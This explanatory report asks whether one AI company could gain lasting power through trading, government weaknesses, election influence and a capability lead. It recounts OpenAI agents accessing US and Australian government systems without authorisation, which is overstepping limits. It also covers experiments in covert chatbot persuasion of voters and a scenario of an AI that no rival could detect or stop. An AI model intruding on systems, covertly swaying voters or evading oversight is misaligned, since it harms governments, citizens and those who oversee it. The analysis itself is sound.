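A company that traded with as much money as Medallion and earned its average return would make about $6.6 billion a year before fees. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's at about $14 billion in February 2026. Both were growing fast but had very large costs, so several billion dollars of trading profit would have made a real difference to them. Alphabet's revenue was about $400 billion in 2025, and $6.6 billion would have been less than 2% of that.

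Trading can bring in more than Medallion does. Jane Street, a trading firm that makes much of its money by standing ready to buy and sell, earned $20.5 billion in net trading revenue in 2024. An AI company that matched it would become much richer, but would still make less from trading than the largest technology companies already make from advertising, software and cloud computing.

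## Could one company find and use weaknesses in a government?

Stanger expected federal records to help Grok find "government vulnerabilities", but she didn't say what kind. She might have meant flaws in the software that agencies run, gaps in the law and in the agencies that enforce it, or times when a government is short of money or political support. Federal records would help a company least in finding software flaws, although those are the weaknesses AI has been most successful at finding.

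### Flaws in software

To find a software flaw, an AI system needs the program's code, or at least a copy to test, and enough skill to notice a mistake that experts have missed. It doesn't need personal data such as tax records. Governments use many of the same operating systems, browsers and open-source code (code that anyone can read and reuse) as everyone else, so a company can look for many of their weaknesses without accessing a government computer. Software that an agency wrote for itself is harder to search because outsiders rarely have the code.

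In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it considered too good at finding and using weaknesses in software to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, nearly all of them without human guidance. Every major operating system and browser had some of these flaws. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

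Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Its first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

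Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real but only 62% were serious.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic (2026) predicted in June that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. Anthropic announced its lead and shared the model, but a company that wanted to exploit governments could have kept quiet and used those months to collect flaws. That advantage would have come from the model rather than from exclusive data, so this danger doesn't depend on Stanger's first premise.

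### AI agents on government websites

In 2026 OpenAI's agents showed that AI could get into a government system without being asked to. On 25 September the company disclosed that agents had accessed public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC passwords, seen nonpublic SEC information or changed anything there. *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) describes the access as unauthorised and reports that the agencies also said no private data had been exposed.

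The research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a simple hack on an Education Department website and failed. The lab found other suspicious activity aimed at the Justice Department and several state governments, but couldn't clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

An earlier incident in Australia was more serious. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some nonpublic data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

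The Australian incident shows that an agent could get past a government's defences by accident, and a company that was trying to would presumably do better. But neither incident shows a company trying to exploit a government, and the information these agents are known to have reached would be of little use to a company seeking power. Getting into a public statistics portal is also very different from controlling a payment system.

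### Gaps in the law

Finding a legal loophole mostly takes public data: statutes, regulations, court decisions and official guidance. The AI has to work out how thousands of rules interact and spot a combination their drafters didn't intend. Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed a system of this kind in *Shelter Check* (2022), partly so that governments could find tax-avoidance schemes and close them early.

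The following year, the same researchers found in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* that OpenAI's GPT-3 did badly on easy questions about simple statutes they had made up. GPT-3 is many generations out of date, and searching a tax code for unintended results has a lot in common with searching software for them. But neither paper shows an AI finding a new loophole that works.

Loopholes are also harder to test than software. A model can run a program and see whether it fails, whereas a tax scheme works only if the tax agency and the courts accept it. American courts can reject a transaction that has no real purpose except to save tax. Since 2010, the penalty has been 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts.

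A government can know about a loophole and still leave it open. In 1997 new American rules let companies choose how the tax system would classify many of their foreign subsidiaries, and multinationals used this to shift profits to low-tax countries. The Treasury announced a fix in January 1998, then withdrew it that June after businesses and members of Congress objected. Better AI would not have helped the Treasury much, because the obstacle was political opposition. But the loophole didn't give any single company an edge, because tax advisers sold the same idea to many clients.

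### Overstretched agencies and dependence on suppliers

Staff cuts and backlogs are mostly public too. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official watchdog inside the American tax agency, reported that the agency had lost about a quarter of its staff by mid-2025. Anyone could infer that the agency would have trouble checking as many returns as before.

The tax agency keeps its scoring formula secret, so outsiders can't easily tell which returns it will audit. A company with millions of tax returns and the results of past audits could train a model to estimate each return's chance of an audit. It could do the same with government payments to learn which invoices officials rarely question. This is probably the best example of how administrative data could expose a weakness that rivals couldn't find. Such a weakness would mainly help people cheat on taxes or contracts, though, and the largest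 companies would gain least because the agency audits them far more often than most taxpayers.

An agency that depends on one supplier gives that supplier more leverage. Contract databases show who supplies the agency, but the supplier can see from its own usage logs how much the agency's work relies on its product.

In June 2025, during a public quarrel, Trump threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that they couldn't cancel most of them without harming the military or NASA. SpaceX now also develops Grok, so one company has both a frontier model and a service the government can't quickly replace.

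### Anthropic and the Department of War

A dispute in 2026 tested how much leverage an AI supplier and a government have over each other. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses, and that Anthropic refused.

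Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. They also told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The legal blog Notice & Comment pointed out that the government could have let the relationship end through ordinary procurement. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

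Anthropic had leverage too. The department allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which suggests it couldn't replace Claude immediately. In April the White House was negotiating to use Mythos Preview in federal agencies while other officials were still trying to blacklist the company, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic, was already using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

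Courts have disagreed about the government's powers. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, called the government's evidence "slim" and struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

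In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues more broadly for the government's side that a critical supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic says the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

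Anthropic could refuse the government's terms, though refusing was expensive, but it couldn't impose its own. This falls well short of controlling a state. The government could withstand the dispute partly because it had alternatives. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable and puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another. If one company's model had been far ahead of the rest, the department would have found it much harder to order its removal.

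### Fiscal and political pressure points

To find out when a government is financially vulnerable, a company would need data on the government's debts, its cash and the investors who hold its bonds. The company's AI would have to forecast a cash shortage and estimate how investors and officials would react, which is a question about cause and effect.

The best-known example is George Soros's bet against the pound in 1992, which needed no secret data. Britain had promised to keep the pound above a fixed value against the German mark, but the high interest rates this required were hurting an economy already in recession. Soros's hedge fund bet about $10 billion that Britain would give up. Many other investors also sold pounds, and on 16 September the government abandoned the policy. Soros made about $1 billion. He had predicted the outcome and helped cause it, but he gained no control over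 what the government did next.

Private data would have been more useful in September 2022, when a British plan for unfunded tax cuts made government bond prices fall sharply. Some pension funds held investments that forced them to raise cash quickly when bond prices dropped, so they sold bonds and pushed prices down further. Someone who knew every fund's position could have seen how dangerous the first fall would be. But those figures were spread among banks and fund managers, and the government's tax and benefit files would not have revealed them. The Bank of England calmed the market by offering to buy up to £65 billion of bonds, and bought about £19 billion. The prime minister, Liz Truss, announced her resignation less than a month after her government published the plan.

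The US Treasury's payment records could help a company predict when the government would run out of cash during a fight in Congress over the federal borrowing limit. But the Treasury publishes daily totals, and independent analysts already use such figures to estimate the date. A company with the detailed records might predict it to within a day or two when others could only identify the week. That precision would be useful to a bond trader, but it wouldn't determine how Congress voted.

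A company can also discover a government's political weak points by asking for offers. In 2017 Amazon invited cities and regions to compete for a second headquarters and received 238 bids. In many of them, officials privately disclosed how much public money they would give up for jobs. New York's leaders offered about $3 billion in incentives. Knowing what they would pay didn't protect Amazon from the local politicians and residents who objected, and it abandoned the New York site in February 2019.

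### From finding a weakness to using it

Software flaws are the government weaknesses that AI companies are best at finding, but also the ones that carry the greatest legal risk to use. Breaking into a government computer is a crime in the United States. A criminal gang may be able to hide abroad, but a large AI company has known offices, executives, bank accounts and datacentres. Prosecutors could charge its staff, agencies could cancel its contracts and courts could freeze its money. Seizing the whole company would be harder. When President Truman took over the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

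These threats work only if someone can connect the attack to the company. OpenAI's agents left traces, but the company took nearly two months to document the Australian break-in, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, says that OpenAI missed the intrusions into American government websites and that Transluce found them. Huamani and Burke say instead that OpenAI's own review found them and that Transluce added new details.

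The company may also hold much of the evidence. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained to OpenAI's chief executive that the company had not released the logs he had requested about separate incidents disclosed in July. A company that had broken into a government system on purpose would have even less reason to hand over its logs, though investigators could seek a court order for them and compare them with the government's own logs.

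Loopholes and financial pressure points are different because using them is often legal. A government can't prosecute a company for following the tax code or for betting openly that a currency will fall, so it has to change the rule or fix the policy. The company's gains would at least be visible, because using a loophole shows up in tax returns and a large bet moves the market before the company has finished placing it.

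### Repairing weaknesses in time

Governments and their suppliers can use the same kind of AI to find flaws first, but an attacker needs only a few that they miss. Suppose a company secretly finds 50 flaws in a government's systems, and defenders have a 95% chance of fixing each one before the company uses it, independently of the others. The chance that they fix all 50 is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%, so the company would very probably have at least one flaw left to use. The defenders would need about a 98.6% chance of fixing each flaw to have an even chance of fixing them all. One remaining flaw might not do much damage, though, because a well-run agency has several layers of protection and monitors its systems for intruders.

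Repair has been slow so far. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of fixes for 75. Its public tally of flaws of every severity listed 97 out of 1,596 as fixed, according to the security site Openwall (2026). Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of repairs suspicious and criticised the company for withholding details. Anthropic's partial explanation was that many of the reports were recent and that it didn't always find out when someone had fixed a flaw. Companies repairing their own code were much faster, and used one of Anthropic's public models to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

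A government can lose time before it starts repairing a flaw. OpenAI reported the break-in to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff didn't see the email until the following afternoon, and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

A government may also need the leading company's model to defend itself. In April 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian agencies from cyberattacks, still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, although the company had briefed it. The Trump administration had spent the previous year cutting the agency's capacity, but Axios could not establish whether this explained the delay. A company in Anthropic's position could gain influence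 without attacking anyone by deciding which agencies got protection first.

Cotra thinks this dependence could become extreme if AI greatly speeds up AI research. A lead of a few months could then put one company's model so far ahead that no rival's model could detect or stop what it was doing, and the police and the military would have to rely on that company to protect them from its own AI. As long as several companies have comparable models, a government can ask one to check for flaws that another might be hiding or using. Anthropic widened access in October 2026 by letting qualifying security professionals apply to use Claude Mythos 5.1, a newer version of the model, but it still decides who qualifies.

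## Could one company predict and change how people vote?

Stanger thought federal data would also help Grok predict how people vote. In some American states, campaigns can already predict this quite accurately from public records, which their rivals can get too. Changing votes is harder. AI chatbots can persuade people who agree to discuss politics with them, but they had very little effect when researchers slipped political arguments into everyday conversations. Still, even a very small effect could decide a close election.

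### How campaigns score voters

Ballots are secret, but American states keep lists of registered voters, which campaigns can get. The lists show which elections each person voted in and, in some states, the party they registered with, according to the Pew Research Center.

To make predictions from a list, a data firm surveys some of the people on it about their politics. It trains a model to link their answers to what the list shows about them, then uses the model to score everyone else. The model might give a 60-year-old registered Democrat who votes in every primary a 95% chance of supporting the Democratic candidate. The political data firm TargetSmart says in *Understanding modeled data* that it trained its party model on more than 56,000 survey responses. The model also uses data on people's consumer interests.

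This consumer data seems to add little. For *Hacking the Electorate* (2015), the political scientist Eitan Hersh studied campaigns' databases and surveyed thousands of the people who used them. He found that campaigns relied mainly on public records, because commercial data had "comparatively limited predictive power". Barack Obama's campaigns, for example, could find young rural voters because nearly every state makes voters' ages public, but no record showed them which voters opposed foreign wars.

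Hersh's evidence is old, and data brokers may have improved since then. But the Pew Research Center also found large gaps in commercial voter files in 2018. One file had no estimate of education for 57% of the people Pew matched to it.

Federal records could fill some of these gaps. Pew Research Center's *Commercial voter files in perspective* (2018) explains that voter files often lose track of people who move, especially if they are young or poor. Tax and benefit agencies may have their new addresses. A company with those records could reach voters whom other campaigns miss, but it couldn't tell from an address whom they support.

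Campaigns also want to know which voters might change their minds. *Voters Perceived in Social Networks and Consumer Files*, a chapter of Hersh's book, reports that public records were a poor guide to this everywhere. So campaigns often focused on getting their existing supporters to vote.

A campaign can find out who is persuadable by sending its message to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who didn't receive it. To distinguish a one-percentage-point effect from chance, it would need at least 20,000 people in each group, and groups that large for each type of voter it wanted to study separately. Few campaigns can afford this, but a company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users could run such experiments all the time. It would still have to ask users how they voted or infer it from what they said.

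### Simulated respondents

A company might also try to predict public opinion with simulated respondents, which are AI-generated answers that stand in for real people's survey answers. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of real Americans and asked it to answer as each of them would. They reported that its answers about voting closely matched the real ones. But the descriptions included each person's party and ideology, which usually make an American's vote easy to guess.

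If the method worked well, a company could try out thousands of slogans overnight on a simulated version of every district. But a simulated population can match the real totals on each question and still combine opinions in ways that real voters don't. Suppose half of all voters want both lower taxes and less immigration, and the other half want neither. A model that answers each question at random would get both totals right, but half of its simulated voters would want one and not the other. A campaign might then write messages for that half, even though no real voter holds those views.

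Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested six language models for this problem. They used 100 questions from each of two American surveys, one about values and one about elections, and calculated:

coverage gap = distance from real people to the nearest simulated person / distance from real people to the nearest other real person

Distance here means how much two people's answers differ. Both distances are at the 95th percentile, so the measure focuses on people with unusual combinations of answers. A score of 1 means the simulated people match as well as another sample of real people would.

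The six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the values survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the election survey, where lower is better. A simple program that drew each answer at random, in the right proportions, scored 1.16 and 1.25. A statistical model that also used the links between pairs of answers scored 1.04 and 1.09. Both methods had the advantage of using the real respondents' answers. Most of the six language models were also small or cheap, but Kumagae and Kaneko tried stronger ones too, and none beat the statistical model.

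Accuracy also varies between groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes a study in Singapore in which simulated answers were more accurate for people who were "young, male, Chinese, and Christian" and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

Opinion on new issues is probably even harder to predict. The American tests used established surveys, and language models may have learned from earlier results or articles about them. The models have much less relevant data when a new candidate appears or a scandal breaks, which is when a campaign most needs to know what people think. A company would then have to poll real voters, which its rivals can also do.

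### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, made the best-known attempt to influence voters with private data. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, had made a personality quiz app that about 300,000 Facebook users took. The app also collected data about their friends, and Facebook estimated that it gathered data on up to 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica bought data on about 30 million American voters from Kogan's company and added it to voter files and consumer records. The consultancy advertised "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans".

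After a three-year investigation, Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), told Parliament that the figure of 5,000 might have been an exaggeration. One of the larger datasets it found had about 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people, and another had only about 50 on each of 160 million. The company mostly used free, widely available software. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside its models' training data, and some of its staff doubted them.

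The ICO also found that the company had not worked on Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, apart from some early enquiries involving a political party's membership data. It suspected that Kogan's data had been used in the 2016 American presidential campaign, but couldn't determine which advertisements had used it.

The ICO was investigating how the company handled data, so it didn't measure whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote. The case shows that a company can get unusual personal data and use it in politics, but it isn't evidence that the data gave the company much influence.

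### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

Chatbots revived the idea that personal data would make political messages much more powerful. *Artificial Influence* (2023) warned that large-scale personalised persuasion could be "a dramatic force multiplier". *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) argued that targeting already worked in many settings, and that AI could remove the cost of profiling people and writing each of them a different message.

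The largest test so far found that personal data made AI chatbots only slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 AI models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Those whose chatbot tried to persuade them typically ended up about 9 points closer to its position than people who had no such conversation.

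The researchers then compared different ways of making the models more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data about the participant | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.32 |
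| Using a newer version of GPT-4o with different final training | 3.50 |

The personal data covered people's existing views, their reasons and nine facts such as age and party. A company with years of someone's private conversations would know far more, so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger benefit from richer data. But smaller tests have also given little evidence that targeting helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

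Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a small open-weight model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model chose its replies. Rival campaigns could therefore build their own persuasive chatbots without relying on a leading AI company. The most persuasive settings tended to produce more false claims. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise.

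In a separate study published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns. In 2024, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. They put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote.

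The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where about 1,500 and 2,100 people took part, according to Scientific American. Chatbots there moved ratings of candidates by about ten points on average, Smithsonian magazine reported. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, said about one in ten participants in those countries changed how they said they would vote, according to *Studies* (2025), a report in The Star.

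Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained after a month in Lin's study, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% remained in theirs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI can be more persuasive than elite debaters, a group that included four world champions.

But all these participants had agreed to take part in a study and talk about what the researchers chose, whereas most voters can close the chat window. Those in Lin's study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out.

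### A chatbot that leans one way

Unlike an ordinary campaign, an AI company can change what its chatbot tells hundreds of millions of people who use it for other purposes. In May 2025 Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. That was easy to notice, but a company that wanted to influence an election would probably be more subtle.

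Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested subtle persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used a normal chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

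The researchers estimated how the participants would have voted on a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved 1% of them towards the chatbot's side, while the single open conversation moved 21%. The 1% estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero, although a broader measure of opinion showed a small change.

One reason was a lack of opportunities. The hidden persuader mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers added features partway through to encourage talk about the economy. The arguments also had little effect on people who did see them. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings saw the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

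The participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but the researchers were paying them to use it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 study in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions, found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

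Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a determined company could also train its model to be persuasive or make it favour certain news sources. However, the researchers chose an issue on which few people have firm views, and they expect a smaller effect in a high-profile election.

A company might have more influence over people who ask its chatbot how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. If Americans had a billion conversations a week with one chatbot, 0.01% would be 100,000 requests. If slanted answers changed one in ten of those votes, that would be 10,000 votes a week, spread across the country.

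Chatbots could also make voters harder to manipulate. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes an experiment with about 3,000 people in which researching political questions with AI improved their knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. But Page thinks AI will strengthen democracy only if competition and openness limit the companies' influence over its answers.

### How many votes a small effect could move

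The effect on an election depends on how many voters a campaign reaches as well as how persuasive it is. As an illustration, suppose a chatbot reaches 20% of voters and persuades 3 in every 100 of them to switch candidates, and half of those are still persuaded on election day. Then:

change in vote share = 3 points × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 points

Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 0.6 points. Given the experiments above, assuming that half the effect lasts is generous if the conversations take place a month before the election.

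In the 2020 presidential election, Joe Biden won Georgia by about 0.2 percentage points, Arizona by 0.3 and Wisconsin by 0.63. If the margin in every state had shifted 0.6 points towards Donald Trump, he would have won Georgia and Arizona, but Biden would have kept Wisconsin and the presidency. In 2000 a far smaller shift would have changed the outcome, because George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

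The calculation also assumes that nobody responds. If the other side reached as many voters with an equally persuasive chatbot, the two effects would roughly cancel. If it reached half as many, the shift in the margin would fall from 0.6 points to 0.3. But rivals can't respond to a campaign they don't know about, which is one advantage of hiding the persuasion inside a popular chatbot.

A chatbot with a small average effect can also change an election's result if enough voters use it. If 60% of voters used the same chatbot and it moved 1% of them, as in the estimate for basic income, the margin would change by 1.2 points. In 2020 that would have been just enough for Trump to win Wisconsin and Pennsylvania as well, and therefore the presidency. An effect this large is unlikely in a presidential race, because most voters have already made up their minds about the candidates.

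### Social platforms

The owner of a social platform can influence an election without changing anyone's opinion, by getting more of one side's supporters to vote. On the day of the 2010 congressional election, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote, along with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Robert Bond and colleagues estimated in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012) that this added about 340,000 votes, mostly through its effect on users' friends. The reminder directly raised turnout among the people who saw it by about 0.4 percentage points.

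A platform could choose whom to remind by party, though Facebook didn't. In a state where 600,000 people vote, a platform might have 600,000 adult users, half of them supporting each candidate. Reminding only one candidate's 300,000 supporters to vote would directly add about 1,200 votes for that candidate, or 0.2 points to the margin.

To do this, the platform has to predict which side people are on, but not very accurately. If it misclassified 10% of each side, it would remind 270,000 supporters and 30,000 opponents, and the candidate would still gain a net 960 votes. Perfect data would add only 240 more, so exclusive records would matter much less here than control of the platform.

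Changing what people see may have less effect. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. This didn't significantly change how polarised the users were or how much they knew about politics. But the researchers didn't test a feed deliberately slanted towards one candidate.

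### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors can also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates), launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation of AI and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors.

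Leading the Future did badly in the 2026 midterm elections. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write the state's AI safety law. Bores lost his primary for Congress, but to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Groups linked to Leading the Future then spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the groups' other spending in the general election went to safe seats.

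Part of the problem was opposition from within the industry. Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. They also argue that voters wanted AI regulation so strongly that no amount of PAC money could have changed the outcome.

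That may go too far, because the elections were bad for Republicans generally. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) links this to the Iran war and rising costs. AI super PACs on both sides also spent only $79 million, about 0.02% of Alphabet's yearly revenue, so the results can't show what a company could achieve by spending billions.

Musk's record is a better guide to what one very rich donor can get. He spent more than $250 million helping Trump and other Republicans in 2024, and Trump then put him in charge of DOGE. The following spring, Musk and groups he funded spent about $20 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and their candidate lost by ten points.

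## Could one company keep the advantage and turn it into lasting control?

A company that could foresee a recession, exploit a government's software flaws or swing a close election would be powerful, but its rivals might soon be able to do the same. To gain lasting control, it would have to stay ahead long enough to use its advantage in a way that nobody could undo. By late 2026 no AI company had a long lead in the models it offered the public, but Anthropic and OpenAI both had far stronger unreleased models.

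### How quickly rivals catch up

A company's capability lead is how far its best model leads the best model available to others. Among released models, these leads have been short. Cotra puts the top three American companies within a few months of one another, and the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, follow some months later. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Logan Graham, who leads its testing for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to have similar models in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By June, Anthropic had cut the upper figure to 12 months.

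Any given AI ability also gets cheaper very quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises work by the research group Epoch AI on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, an analysis that costs $1 million now would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two years.

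This makes it hard to keep any given level of ability out of other people's reach. But the cheaper model in that example also came from OpenAI, so a falling price doesn't show that rivals are catching up. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the falling price is one reason the leading companies have less to fear from open-weight models than it appears (Tabarrok, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, 2026). Their newest models are smarter, and also cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

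Cheap access to last year's AI abilities could help a government find many of the flaws in its own software, but it wouldn't help a trader much, because a forecast only makes money if it is better than everyone else's.

Governments might also slow the spread of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned American policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Criminals can download these models, so the warnings may be justified. But both companies would benefit from closer scrutiny of open-weight competitors, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out.

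A rival with an equally good model might still be unable to match the leader's results. James Tillman explains why in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), an essay from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. Early reasoning models stopped improving once they had used about as much computing power on a task as they had used on tasks in training, but some newer ones keep improving far beyond that point. A company with enough datacentres could therefore use 100 or 10,000 times the usual amount of computing power on one important problem, while a poorer company with the same model couldn't.

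Tillman expects this to work best where a model can easily recognise partial progress, as in mathematics or hacking. Forecasting is less suitable, because nobody can be sure until next year that a forecast of next year's unemployment has improved.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates there. Some of the unreleased models' results are public. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years.

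Many employees think these models are too dangerous to release, and some people at both companies want to reserve future ones for internal use. Anthropic had already said in August that it didn't plan to release an internal "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company could therefore become the only user of the strongest AI out of caution, even if nobody there was seeking power. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

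Using a model before anyone else can also help a company stay ahead. In September 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that GPT-6 Astra had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. His team had become so much more productive that it brought some of its plans forward by six months. Three days later OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and credited a newer model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The technology writer Liberty (2026) concludes in *Living One Model Ahead* that by the time competitors can use one model, its developer may already be using the next.

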